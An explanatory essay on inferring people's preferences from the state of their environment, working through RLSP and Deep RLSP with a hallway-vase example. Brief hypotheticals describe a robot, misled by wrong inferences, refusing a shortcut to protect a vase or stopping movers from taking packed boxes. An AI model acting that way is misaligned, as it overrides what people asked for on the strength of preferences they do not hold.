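# How the State of the World Can Mislead an AI About What People Want

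## How an observed state becomes evidence about what people want

Reward learning is the branch of AI research that tries to infer what people want from evidence about them, so that a machine can pursue it. People produce most of this evidence deliberately, by demonstrating a task or choosing between two examples of a machine's behaviour. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) added a source that requires no extra effort from anyone. People have usually lived or worked in a place before a robot arrives, and they have arranged it to suit themselves, so the state of the place is also evidence of what they want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of shoes in a neat row by a front door, which someone must have lined up.

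The evidence matters most for wishes that people forget to state. A reinforcement learning system learns whatever behaviour earns the most numerical reward, so it has no reason to protect anything the reward leaves out. People leave out a great deal because so many of their wishes are already satisfied. For example, they don't think to ask a waiter not to knock over the wine cabinet. One remedy is to penalise a robot for any change it makes, but Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, point out that such a robot might go out and buy a coffee rather than make one, to avoid using the water and the coffee machine. The robot would do better if it knew which changes people mind.

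To infer what people want from the state of a room, a robot needs assumptions about how the room got that way: how long people had been there, what would have happened without them, and how carefully they acted. If those assumptions are wrong, the robot can infer a preference that nobody holds. The arithmetic of the inference shows where each assumption enters.

### A hallway with a vase in it

Alice tells a household robot to go to the door at the far end of her hallway. The shortest route goes straight through a vase, which she does not mention. The vase is intact when the robot starts.

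The robot is the *observer*. The *state* of the hallway is its complete condition at one moment, and the *observed state*, s0, is the one the observer finds on arrival. *Features* are the measurable aspects of a state that someone might care about, such as the number of broken vases or whether anybody is at the door. A *reward*, θ, is a list of weights, one for each feature. The value of a state to Alice is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The goal she gave the robot, the *specified reward*, has a weight of one on being at the door and zero on everything else. Her own reward may well have a negative weight on broken vases, which the observer has to infer.

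The *dynamics* are the rules for how states change, both through actions and on their own. A whole vase stays whole until something hits it, and a broken one stays broken. The *past horizon*, T, is the number of time steps the observer assumes Alice had been acting, and the *starting state*, s−T, is the condition of the hallway when she began.

The observer also needs a model of how Alice's wants lead to her actions. The standard model treats her as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that she takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, where the value counts all the reward she can expect from then on. When two actions differ little in value she picks almost at random, and when they differ a lot she nearly always picks the better one. Suppose that each day Alice either walks round the vase or blunders into it. Even if she doesn't care about vases, blundering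 into one gets her socks wet, so suppose it is 2.94 units worse than walking round. The model then gives her a probability of 1/(1 + e^2.94), or 0.05, of blundering into the vase. If she also cares about the vase, so that breaking it is a further 2.35 units worse, the probability falls to 0.005. These figures are invented and treat each day as a separate choice, but they show how Alice's concern for the vase, which the observer cannot see, affects how often she has accidents, which leave traces.

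### Adding up the pasts

The *likelihood* of a reward is the probability that s0 would have come about if that reward were Alice's. The observer never saw her act, so it has to allow for everything she might have done. Take a "past" to be one complete history: a starting state, then an action and the resulting state for each time step, up to the moment when the observer arrives. The likelihood that Shah and colleagues use is a sum:

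p(s0 | θ) = the sum of p(past | θ) over every past that ends in s0

The probability of any one past is a product:

p(past | θ) = p(s−T) × (choice probability × dynamics probability) for step 1 × … × the same for step T

The choice probability is the Boltzmann probability that Alice would take that action in that state if her reward were θ. The dynamics probability is the chance that the action then leads to the next state in the history. Only the choice probabilities depend on θ. A reward therefore gains likelihood only by making the choices in some history that ends in s0 more probable than other rewards would.

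A broken vase never mends, so the vase in the hallway can be intact only if Alice walked around it every day. An indifferent Alice walks around it with probability 0.95 each day, so her probability of doing this for 100 days in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. For a careful Alice, the probability over the same 100 days is 0.61.

| What Alice wants | Chance that she breaks the vase on a given day | Likelihood of an intact vase after 100 days |
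|---|---|---|
| The vase broken | 0.5 | under 10⁻³⁰ |
| Nothing in particular | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| The vase intact | 0.005 | 0.61 |
| The vase intact above almost everything | 0.0005 | 0.95 |

Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into beliefs. The odds between two rewards after seeing the state equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. The resulting probability of each candidate reward is the observer's *posterior*. Here the likelihood ratio of the careful reward to the indifferent one is about 100, so an observer that started with even odds ends up 99% sure that Alice cares about the vase. An observer that started with a 1% probability that she cares ends up at about even odds.

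A broken vase would have been much weaker evidence in the other direction. An indifferent Alice breaks it within 100 days with probability 0.994 and a careful one with probability 0.39, a ratio of 2.5, because even careful people have accidents over a long enough period. Some features give no evidence at all. If Alice would have crossed the hallway carpet equally often whatever she thought of carpets, the carpet's condition is equally likely under every carpet preference, and the observer's belief doesn't change. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe the general principle in terms of effort. A vase stays whole only if somebody takes care to avoid breaking it, so an intact vase is unlikely under most rewards, and the few that make it likely gain weight. Dust settles under nearly any reward, so a dusty vase should barely change the observer's estimate.

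Jeon and colleagues write the likelihood differently. They treat the state itself as a choice that people made from all the states they could have left behind, and they score each state by the average reward of the pasts that end there. The two versions differ when Alice wants nothing. The average then makes every state equally probable, while the sum makes a state more probable the more pasts lead to it, which lets the observer discount a mess that would have happened anyway. Jeon and colleagues also note that any inference from implicit choices is risky because the observer has to guess which options people had, and may guess wrong.

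### RLSP and its gridworld tests

Even a small room has too many possible pasts to work through by hand, so Shah and colleagues built an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It starts with a guess at θ and improves it in small steps. At each step, it weights every past that ends in s0 by its probability under the current guess, finds the change in θ that would make Alice's choices in each past more probable, and moves θ by the weighted average of these changes. The algorithm uses dynamic programming, which carries running totals from one time step to the next, so it doesn't have to list the pasts one at a time, though it still needs a complete list of states. It produces a single best-fitting reward rather than a full posterior. Shah and colleagues also tried a sampling method that estimates the whole posterior, but it was slower and noisier, and they took it no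 further.

They tested RLSP in gridworlds, rooms made of a few squares, where they knew the dynamics exactly and wrote the features by hand. In each room the specified reward left out part of the true reward, and the robot pursued a weighted sum of the specified reward and the one RLSP inferred. They compared this robot with three baselines. The first followed the specified reward alone, and the second was also penalised for any departure from the features of s0. The third used relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises a robot for making other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

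| Test | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, instructions mention the train | succeeds | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds |
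| Batteries, instructions omit the train | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The vase room is a small version of Alice's hallway, and both penalties protect the vase as well as RLSP does. The methods differ when something should change. In one room a toy train runs around a track, and the robot with the deviation penalty immediately breaks it, because a broken train stays where it was. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, because no preference about the position helps explain s0. In the apple room, the robot has no instructions. There are three apple trees, and a basket that was empty when Alice started now holds two apples. RLSP gives a positive weight to apples in the basket, so its robot keeps picking, while the other robots harvest nothing. In the battery room, Alice started with two batteries, one is left,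 and the train is running. RLSP infers that she wants the train to run, so the robot fetches the last battery when the train needs it. Under both penalties, using a battery counts as damage. RLSP fails only the test in which the vase is so far from any route Alice would take that her not breaking it is almost no evidence that she wants it intact.

The inferred rewards included some spurious preferences. In the vase room, RLSP also learned a small liking for carpets, because the paths to Alice's door crossed them. In the apple room, it learned a dislike of apples on trees and a slight liking for carrying apples. In the battery room, it learned that Alice does not want batteries, because wanting to get rid of batteries leads to nearly the same state as wanting the train to run. These spurious weights did no harm in the tests, which scored the robot's behaviour in the same room that had produced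 them. In a house with a drawer full of spare batteries, a dislike of batteries could matter a good deal. The carpet weight shrank almost to nothing when RLSP no longer knew where Alice had started and had to consider many more routes, which suggests that the weight came from comparing too few possible pasts. The battery weight shrank only slightly, because it came from a second explanation of the same state, which considering more pasts does not rule out.

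Shah and colleagues designed the rooms to show what the method can and cannot do, and they tuned the trade-off between the two rewards for every method. The results show that a single state can contain usable information about several kinds of preference, but not how often it does in a real house.

### Deep RLSP

Environments larger than a gridworld usually have too many states to list. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the full sum with samples. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, starts at s0 and simulates backwards for up to ten steps, using one learned model to predict the previous action and another to predict the previous state. From the state it reaches, it simulates forwards, following the behaviour that the current reward favours. It then raises the weights of features that appear in the backward runs and lowers the weights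 of those that appear in the forward runs. Suppose the vase is whole in s0, but the current reward estimate implies that Alice wants it broken. The forward runs break the vase, while the backward runs keep it whole because a broken vase could not have become whole again by s0. The weight on broken vases therefore falls.

Lindner and colleagues tested this in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where a trained policy stood in for Alice and the evidence was one to fifty snapshots of it. From ten snapshots of a simulated runner, Deep RLSP scored 6,917 at running forwards, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 13,236. On the task of balancing a pole, it averaged 303 out of 1,000 from one snapshot, over three runs that differed widely. A shortcut that ignores the past and rewards resemblance to the snapshot scored 6 on that task. But the same shortcut beat Deep RLSP at running backwards,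 by 12,443 to 5,730. MuJoCo snapshots include the speed of each joint, so a snapshot of a runner in motion nearly reveals the goal. In the battery gridworld, the shortcut wrongly favored leaving batteries unused. Simulating the past seems to help when s0 is a by-product of what Alice wanted, as a depleted battery drawer is, and to add little when s0 already looks like the goal.

### Why the features have to come from somewhere

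Lindner and colleagues explain why a flexible model can't replace the list of features by learning what matters from s0 alone. A single state contains too little information to identify the relevant features, and the best fit is likely to be a degenerate reward function that rewards only s0.

In the hallway example, the likelihood in the table above rises from 0.61 to 0.95 as Alice grows more obsessive, and it approaches 1 with a large enough weight. An intact vase is therefore no evidence against her being fanatical. A reward for keeping s0 exactly as it is can have at least as high a likelihood, and it also covers every other detail, such as the angle of the umbrella and the letter on the mat. An observer with that reward would have to treat any movement in the hallway as a loss, including its own walk to the door.

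A fixed set of features and a prior that favours small weights both constrain the fit. The features limit Alice's possible wants to matters such as broken vases and doors. Shah and colleagues wrote their features by hand and used a Gaussian prior. Deep RLSP learns its features before fitting weights to them, by training a network to compress and reconstruct states from random activity in the environment. Random activity almost never balances a pole, so for that task Lindner and colleagues had to add examples from an expert. In the gridworlds they went back to the hand-written features, because a door there is just one more square and training does not push the network to single it out.

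The choice of features also determines which mistakes an observer can make. The resemblance shortcut ignored the vase in the gridworld partly because the feature counted broken vases, and the count was zero, so there was nothing to reward. Lindner and colleagues expect that the shortcut would have behaved properly if the feature had counted unbroken vases.

### What became of the method

No paper from 2024 to 2026 seems to have extended RLSP or Deep RLSP directly. The closest related work is in cognitive science. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for inferring a person's goal from one snapshot, for instance which word someone was spelling with letter blocks when a fire alarm sent them out of the room. The method also sums over possible pasts, but it includes pasts of every length and allows for a snapshot taken partway through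 the task. It uses sampling techniques from computer graphics, so it needs about 10 samples per goal where an earlier method needed more than 300,000. Its estimates correlate strongly with the judgements of 200 people, which is good evidence that people read scenes in roughly this way, though not that they read them correctly. The method also picks one goal from a short list and does not try to recover the side effects that someone would mind.

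The underlying idea has been more successful than the algorithms. *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (2024) claims that the layout of a home contains enough information about its owners' preferences for a robot to tidy it without further guidance, and uses a language model to extract those preferences. In *OMAR* (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a language model works out how a shelf is organised and puts new objects where they fit. In theoretical work, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures how catastrophic an AI's conduct is by how far it undoes benefits such as those of past human activity. It cites Shah and colleagues for the premise that such activity makes the starting state informative.

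Unlike the gridworld studies, the household work uses data from real people. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people make 432 arrangements of household objects in pantries, fridges and cabinets. People were less consistent than the rule-following characters in earlier datasets, and the same person might put a jar of peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions. Methods that used both the current state of the room and the person's earlier arrangements did better than methods that used only one, so a single state left out some of the evidence about what the person wanted. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) reports that existing models struggle when the half-arranged room contains mistakes.

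These systems have no explicit likelihood. A language model that looks at a shelf and proposes a place for the jam has no explicit assumptions about how long the owner had been arranging it or how careful they were. It still relies on similar assumptions, because the shelf is evidence of what the owner wants only if the owner, and not the previous tenant, put things there on purpose. RLSP has the advantage that its assumptions are explicit in its formula.

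### What the likelihood takes for granted

The observer has to choose T, the number of steps in each past. In the hallway, T is the exponent on 0.95 and 0.995, so the strength of the evidence depends on it. The dynamics contribute a factor at every step, so the observer also has to know them already. Shah and colleagues concede that this assumption is unrealistic, but say they need it because without the dynamics it is hard to tell whether people produced a feature of s0 at all.

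The choice probabilities assume an actor who is roughly rational in the Boltzmann sense, meaning that her mistakes are random and she makes worse ones less often. They also assume that she is alone, since one θ governs every action in every past. Most hallways are used by several people, and Lindner and colleagues expect that such settings will need new algorithms. Finally, θ is constant over time, which rules out an Alice who loved the vase in spring but had tired of it by autumn.

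The last assumption is that Alice acts only on what she wants for the hallway itself, never to influence what someone will conclude from it. This is easy to miss because no symbol stands for it. The sum includes pasts in which she was careful and pasts in which she was lucky, but none in which she heard that a robot was coming and set out a vase for it to find.

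## Wrong assumptions about how long people acted and where they started

Suppose Alice moved in ten days ago, and the observer assumes she has lived with the vase for 100 days. The vase is intact either way, so its condition doesn't reveal the mistake. But the observer counts the 90 days before she moved in as days she spent walking round the vase.

Each assumed day multiplies the evidence that she cares by 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05, so the evidence grows exponentially with T.

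| Assumed T | Chance of an intact vase if Alice is indifferent | Chance if she is careful | Likelihood ratio | Belief that she cares, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 30 days | 0.21 | 0.86 | 4 | 80% |
| 100 days | 0.006 | 0.61 | about 100 | 99% |
| 365 days | under 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 | about 20 million | over 99.9999% |

With the correct T, the observer only weakly suspects that Alice cares, but with T = 100 the same evidence makes it almost certain.

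An observer that assumes too long a past also overestimates how much Alice cares about the vase. Over a year, even a careful Alice would probably have broken it by accident, while a fanatical Alice, who values the vase above almost everything, would have kept it whole with probability 0.83. An observer that assumes a year therefore favours the fanatical reward over the careful one by a factor of five. If it assumes ten days, it favours them almost equally.

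The simplest remedy is to find out when Alice moved in. Failing that, the observer can consider several values of T, provided that it averages the likelihoods and not the likelihood ratios. If it thinks 10 days and 100 days are equally likely, the probability of an intact vase is 0.30 if Alice is indifferent and 0.78 if she is careful, so the observer ends up 72% sure that she cares. That is much closer to the 61% it would reach by assuming 10 days than to the 99% it would reach by assuming 100, because if Alice is indifferent, an intact vase suggests that she hasn't been there long.

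### RLSP with the wrong horizon

To test the effect of a wrong T, Shah and colleagues varied the value that RLSP assumed in their gridworlds and measured how much true reward the robot earned. They did not give RLSP Alice's starting state. When RLSP has that state, it often detects a wrong T, because no past of the assumed length connects the starting state to s0. An observer that knows what a place looked like when Alice arrived can run the same check.

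When T was too short, performance got worse. One or two actions by Alice could have served many different goals, so the observer learns little about which one she had.

When T was too long, RLSP still learned what the robot should not do, because the extra steps only increased confidence that Alice was protecting the vase. In these rooms that conclusion was true, because the experimenters had included a penalty for broken vases in the true reward. The experiment therefore could not reveal the harm in the hallway example, where the extra confidence may be in a preference that Alice doesn't have.

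A long T did make the inference fail in the apple task, in which the robot should infer from two apples in a basket that Alice wants apples picked. If she collected only two in 100 steps, when she could have collected many more, she can't have wanted them much. In an invented example, a keen picker takes an apple on one step in five, and an indifferent picker takes one on one step in fifty. Two apples in ten steps favour the keen picker by about 20 to 1, but two apples in 100 steps favour the indifferent one by more than four million to one. The same basket can therefore be evidence for or against the wish, depending on the assumed T.

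So an overlong T affects two kinds of preference differently. Each extra step counts as another time Alice avoided the things she avoided, but also as another time she passed up a chance to do more of the things she did.

The battery task fails for a more specific reason. The train's remaining charge shows that Alice put a battery in two steps before the robot arrived. She had at most two batteries, and each lasts ten steps. If the past was 100 steps long, the train must have stood still for most of it while a spare battery was available, until Alice used it at step 98. She would have acted much sooner if she wanted the train to run, and would have had no reason to act if she didn't care. No reward makes this history likely, so the inference gets worse.

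Shah and colleagues conclude that T, the assumed length of time people acted, has to be set appropriately, but that errors in it are not dangerous because performance falls gradually to what the robot would have achieved with the specified reward alone. Later in the paper, they caution that this robustness may be specific to their gridworlds, because people in the real world make long plans with many parts. An observer whose T covers only part of such a plan might infer a bad reward, and they did not know how serious this problem would be.

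Graceful failure is also unreliable because it depends on the error leaving the inferred weights close to zero, in which case the robot follows its instructions. The error in the hallway instead increases the weight on the vase. A robot that is wrongly 99% sure that Alice cares about the vase does not fall back on its instructions, and it may refuse a shortcut to protect something she would happily have given away.

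### Where Alice started

Time spent near the vase is only a proxy for how many chances Alice had to break it. That number also depends on her route, and therefore on where she started.

This is why RLSP failed in the room with the far-away vase, where Alice started in a corner and had no reason to pass the vase on the way to her goal. When Shah and colleagues withheld the starting state and had RLSP treat every state as an equally likely start, the robot avoided the vase. Under that assumption, Alice might have started at the purple door. The shortest path from there to her goal goes through the vase, so she would have had to go around it to leave it intact.

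Shah and colleagues say that uncertainty about where Alice started counterintuitively improves the result, because it stops RLSP from overfitting to the few pasts that a known start allows. But Alice really did start in the corner, so her behavior contained no evidence about vases. RLSP reached the right answer by considering journeys she never made, and it would have drawn the same conclusion if she had been indifferent to vases, because she would have left the same state. When Lindner and colleagues ran Deep RLSP in the same room, it learned nothing significant about the vase, and unlike Shah and colleagues, they consider that the correct result.

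Suppose Alice has lived in the house for 100 days, but the observer doesn't know whether her daily route passes the vase in the hallway. If it does, the observer should be 99% sure that she cares about the vase. If it doesn't, the vase is no evidence either way. An observer that thinks the two equally likely should be 61% sure, the same as if it knew Alice had walked past the vase for ten days. That belief is reasonable given what the observer knows, but mistaken if it could have found out her route.

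In the other rooms, not knowing the starting state changed the inferred weights but did not harm the robot's behaviour. In the room where Alice's path passed the vase, the penalty for broken vases shrank because many of the newly possible starts gave her no chance to break it. The reward for apples in the basket also shrank, since the basket might already have held one or two when she began. In the battery room, RLSP inferred a tiny reward for the train losing its charge, because Alice had let it run down in some of the possible pasts, but the robot still delivered the battery.

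Shah and colleagues infer that the distribution over starting states doesn't need to be chosen with special care. That seems right for rooms of a few squares, but it is less convincing for a house. Almost every possible arrangement of a house's contents is a jumble, so an observer that assumes a long past and a uniform distribution over starting states could credit Alice with order that a builder or a previous owner created. A photograph from the day she moved in would help the observer far more than a uniform distribution.

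### Looking back only ten steps

Deep RLSP avoids much of the problem by no longer treating T as a fact about Alice. In the exact calculation, what probably happened just before s0 depends on where Alice started. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Alice walking out of San Francisco airport. An observer should infer that she flew in from New York if it knows she started there, or from Tokyo if she started there instead. To preserve this information, Lindner and colleagues would have had to train their backward models only on runs of exactly T steps from plausible starting states.

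Lindner and colleagues instead trained the models on a varied collection of runs, so the models learn what tends to come before a state, wherever the run started and however long ago. Researchers can then choose the horizon T for convenience. The algorithm begins with one backward step and adds another each time the reward updates become small, or after ten updates at most, until it reaches ten steps. Lindner and colleagues found this gradual lengthening crucial, since short runs are much easier to fit than long ones. They got worse results with horizons of up to 30 steps, probably because each backward prediction builds on the errors of the one before.

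In exchange, the algorithm loses the starting state. In principle, it could infer that Alice began in s0 and did nothing, in which case every feature of the room would have been there from the start. Lindner and colleagues did not see this happen. They tested a partial repair, which gives more weight to backward runs that end somewhere resembling a plausible start. It changed nothing in the gridworlds and had mixed effects on the simulated robots. With fifty snapshots, the score for running forwards rose from 6,078 to 7,657, but with ten snapshots, one of the hopping scores fell from 2,998 to 1,544. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the data don't support much beyond their conclusion that the repair makes little difference.

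The algorithm also does not account for anything that happened more than ten steps ago. Deep RLSP learned to balance a simulated cheetah on its front leg from one snapshot of the pose, but the cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell over. Lindner and colleagues suspect this is because the short horizon leaves behaviour unstable over longer periods. An observer like this in Alice's hallway would be neither misled by a false belief that she had lived there for years nor helped by a true one.

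### The day before the move

RLSP also assumes that Alice planned only for the reward she would get up to the moment the robot arrived. It therefore treats s0 as her final result, although most people are in the middle of something at any given moment.

Suppose the robot arrives the day before Alice moves house, when her living room is full of packed boxes. She packed them for the move, but the calculation leaves out everything after s0, including the move. Each box takes her one unit of effort to pack and will bring her five units of benefit tomorrow. The observer counts the effort but not the benefit, so if it assumes she doesn't value the boxes themselves, it gives a probability of only 0.27 that she packs each one, and less than one in a hundred billion that she packs all 20. If it instead assumes she values having each box in her living room at five units, the probability of 20 boxes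 is 0.70. The observer concludes that Alice wants boxes in her living room, and a robot trying to help her might pack more or stop the movers from taking them.

The fix is to model Alice as planning past the robot's arrival. Wanting to move then explains the 20 boxes as well as wanting boxes does, so the observer's prior decides between them. It should favor moving, since far more people move house than collect packed boxes. This works only if the observer's hypotheses about what she wants include moving. Inferring preferences from a state doesn't require assuming that her plans end at s0. RLSP inherited that assumption from a method for learning from demonstrations, where it makes sense because a demonstration ends when the person has finished it.

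In RLSP, T is therefore both how long Alice had been acting and a limit on how far ahead she was looking. The horizon experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate the harm done by each mistake.

### Inferring how far ahead people look

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a record of someone's actions, have studied the part of this problem that concerns how far ahead people plan. They usually express this as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A reward 100 steps away keeps more than a third of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 but almost none at 0.9.

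An observer that sees only s0 has less evidence than one that watched every action, so it cannot distinguish between rewards that the second observer could not. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour, each possible past has the same probability under both, and so s0 has the same likelihood under both.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a tiny error about the discount factor can produce a badly wrong reward. Their explanation uses three locations, which could be the bedroom, kitchen and front door of Alice's house. She can go from the bedroom straight to the door or through the kitchen. Any reward can be turned into a second one by adding 90 points for entering the kitchen and subtracting 100 for leaving it for the door. The loss comes one step after the gain, so a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks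 it to 90 and the two cancel. An observer that assumes 0.9 cannot tell the two rewards apart, however long it watches. But if Alice's discount factor is 0.91, the loss counts for 91, and the kitchen route is one point worse under the second reward than under the first. Multiplying the added amounts by a thousand makes it a thousand points worse, enough to change her choice of route.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all ways of behaving identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. They show that even a tiny mismatch between the assumed and actual discount factors can lead to an error of 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards. A small mismatch is about the best we can expect, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal.

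Their theorem describes the worst case, so it needs only one bad pair of rewards. The bad pairs depend on large reward terms that offset each other on particular movements. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might exclude such pairs, as long as the true reward stays in the set. RLSP's short feature list and its prior for small weights are restrictions of this kind, so the hallway observer is probably safer than the theorem implies, though nobody seems to have worked out by how much.

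The observer might try to learn the discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies several experts who want the same thing but look different distances ahead, like doctors who agree on what is good for patients but differ in how quickly they take them off a ventilator. In one small test with two experts, every pair of discount factors that Yao and colleagues tried had a reward that explained both experts perfectly, so the experts' behaviour could not be used to tell which pair was right. About 40% of those rewards did badly on new tasks.

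Adding a third expert changed this. In all three test environments, only the true discount factors allowed a reward that fitted all three experts, because each new expert adds more constraints than unknowns. The algorithms did not always find the exact values. In one environment they estimated about 0, 0.35 and 1, which put the experts in the right order but did not match their true factors. The inferred rewards still transferred well to new tasks in most cases. These results are discouraging for an AI that infers preferences from the traces of one person, like Alice in her hallway, but more hopeful when several people with the same aims have left traces.

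It can also help to assume that people look less far ahead than they do. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) gave their algorithms limited demonstrations from experts whose true discount factor was 0.99. In all four tasks, the learned behaviour differed from the expert's in the fewest states when the algorithms assumed a lower discount factor, meaning a shorter horizon. They attribute this to overfitting. The further ahead a person may be looking, the more ways of behaving some reward could justify, and a learner with little data picks one that fits its examples by chance. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, their formula for the number of justifiable behaviours rises from 1 at a discount factor of zero to more than 10⁴⁹ as the factor approaches one.

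The best discount factor varied with the amount of data, so this result doesn't justify assuming that Alice is short-sighted. It was high when demonstrations were scarcest, because looking ahead helped the learner fill in states it had not seen, then fell and rose again as data accumulated. Xu and colleagues chose the factor by cross-validation, setting aside a fifth of the demonstrations and keeping the factor that best predicted them. This worked nearly as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert. An observer that sees only a single state has no demonstrations to set aside. At most, it could fit its assumptions to the kitchen and test them on the hallway, if the same person arranged both.

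A wrong horizon helps in one paper and ruins the inference in another. Xu and colleagues, who found that it can help, judged each reward in the environment where they had learned it and with the horizon they had used to learn it, so errors in the reward and the horizon can offset each other. The danger comes from separating the reward from that horizon and using it elsewhere, as the failed transfers in the work of Yao and colleagues suggest. A household robot does this when it infers Alice's reward under an assumption about her horizon and then plans its own actions over its own horizon.

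### Wants that changed

So far, a longer history of Alice's actions has always been better evidence of what she wants, provided she really acted for that long. That depends on her having wanted the same thing throughout. People change their behaviour as they learn what they like and how a place works, but the results of some early choices remain. The order of a kitchen drawer may date from the first week, before its owner knew what she would cook.

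Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who were still learning their way around a small grid. An observer tried to infer their reward from 25 candidates, starting with a 4% probability on the true one. When the observer assumed the learner's behaviour was fixed, that probability was still barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. The earliest demonstrations misled it most. The observer did much better when it allowed for learning, even if it had the details of the learning process wrong. In one set of tests, it gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% under most of the incorrect settings tried for the learning process.

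A learner can even reveal more about her preferences than an expert. Giles and Chan describe a choice between two actions, one supposed to produce an apple and the other a banana, when in fact each produces either fruit at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so her choices reveal nothing about her taste in fruit. A learner tends to repeat an action that brought the fruit she likes and to switch after getting the other fruit. But this information lies in the order of events, which a bowl of fruit at the end of the day doesn't preserve.

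Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can be sure of when it watches someone learn, such as a viewer finding out which films she enjoys. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time, it can predict the best choice by guessing whatever she chose last. But it cannot in general learn how much better one option is than another, however long it watches. A viewer who soon settles on thrillers may never show whether she finds comedies dull or unbearable. Under the stronger assumption that her choices converge to Boltzmann-rational ones, the observer can recover the sizes of her preferences by averaging over her choices. A robot needs those sizes when it has to choose, for example, between breaking a vase and reaching the door late.

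In both of these papers, the person's underlying reward stays the same while she learns about it or about the world. The problem is harder if Alice loved the vase and then tired of it. Suppose she has lived with it for 100 days, and the observer is trying to tell whether she has cared throughout or stopped caring ten days ago. The probability of an intact vase is 0.61 if she has cared throughout and 0.38 if she stopped, a ratio of 1.6. The observer would have the same ratio after only ten days, because what happened in the first 90 days is equally likely either way. So although the long record is strong evidence that she used to care, it is weak evidence that she still does.

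An observer that allows for such changes should never become very sure that Alice cares about the vase now. If she has a 1% chance each day of switching between caring and not caring, the observer's confidence that she cares today levels off at about 83%, however many years the vase has stood there. Each day the vase survives adds a little evidence that she cares, but also another chance that she has changed her mind. RLSP's confidence has no such limit, because it assumes her reward stayed the same throughout the past.

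The same reasoning applies to people who have left. Suppose a previous tenant lived with the vase for 90 days and left it behind when Alice moved in. The vase has now been intact for 100 days, but Alice has lived there for only ten of them. The other 90 favour the view that the previous tenant cared about the vase by 64 to 1, though the tenant apparently didn't care enough to take it.

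## Decay, accidents and natural order mistaken for choices

Even in a house nobody touches, dust settles, paint fades and the ground occasionally shakes. An observer inferring Alice's wishes from her hallway has to discount whatever would have happened anyway, and the likelihood does this through its model of the dynamics. If that model makes a feature of s0 probable whatever she chose, the feature is little evidence for any particular reward. If the model omits the natural process behind the feature, the observer attributes the feature to her choices and infers that she wanted it. RLSP put no weight on the toy train's position because its dynamics model already included the train's movement.

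### The dusty vase

Rohin Shah, co-lead author on the RLSP paper, gives a small example of the mistake. An observer can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust gathers by itself. It finds a dusty vase and infers that Alice wants it dusty.

Suppose the observer thinks that dust has a 0.01 probability of appearing on a vase by itself over 100 days, and a 0.9 probability if Alice wants it there. A dusty vase then favours "she wants dust" by 90 to 1, which moves the observer from even odds to about 99% confidence. An observer with an accurate model of how dust settles would put the two probabilities at about 0.95 and 0.99, a ratio of 1.04, so it would learn almost nothing from the dust about what Alice wants.

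The difference between these two observers is small per day but large over 100 days. A daily chance of 0.0001 that the vase becomes dusty adds up to 0.01 over that period, while a daily chance of 0.03 adds up to 0.95. An error of three percentage points in one daily probability is enough to make an observer infer a strong preference that does not exist.

The false certainty goes away quickly if the observer gives some weight to the possibility that dust gathers by itself. The observer should average the likelihoods over the dynamics it considers possible, just as it would average over possible past horizons when the horizon is unknown.

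| Observer's belief that dust gathers by itself | Chance of dust if Alice is indifferent | Chance if she wants dust | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 46 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Common sense about people also helps. If the observer starts out believing that one person in a thousand wants a dusty vase, evidence that favors this wish by 90 to 1 raises the probability to only about 8%. But this depends on the observer already knowing what people tend to think of dust. An observer knows much less about how tall people want their hedges or how warm they want their cellars.

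An observer that is wrong about how the world changes can also miss a preference that Alice really has. Suppose the vase is clean after 100 days. If dust gathers by itself, the probability of a clean vase is 0.9 if Alice likes clean vases and 0.05 if she is indifferent, so a clean vase is 18 times as likely if she likes them. The observer that thinks dust hardly ever appears expects a clean vase with probability 0.99 even if Alice is indifferent, so it gives her no credit for dusting. It might then let the vase get dirty while it looks after another vase that it thinks she wants dusty.

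### How far knowledge of the world can be trusted

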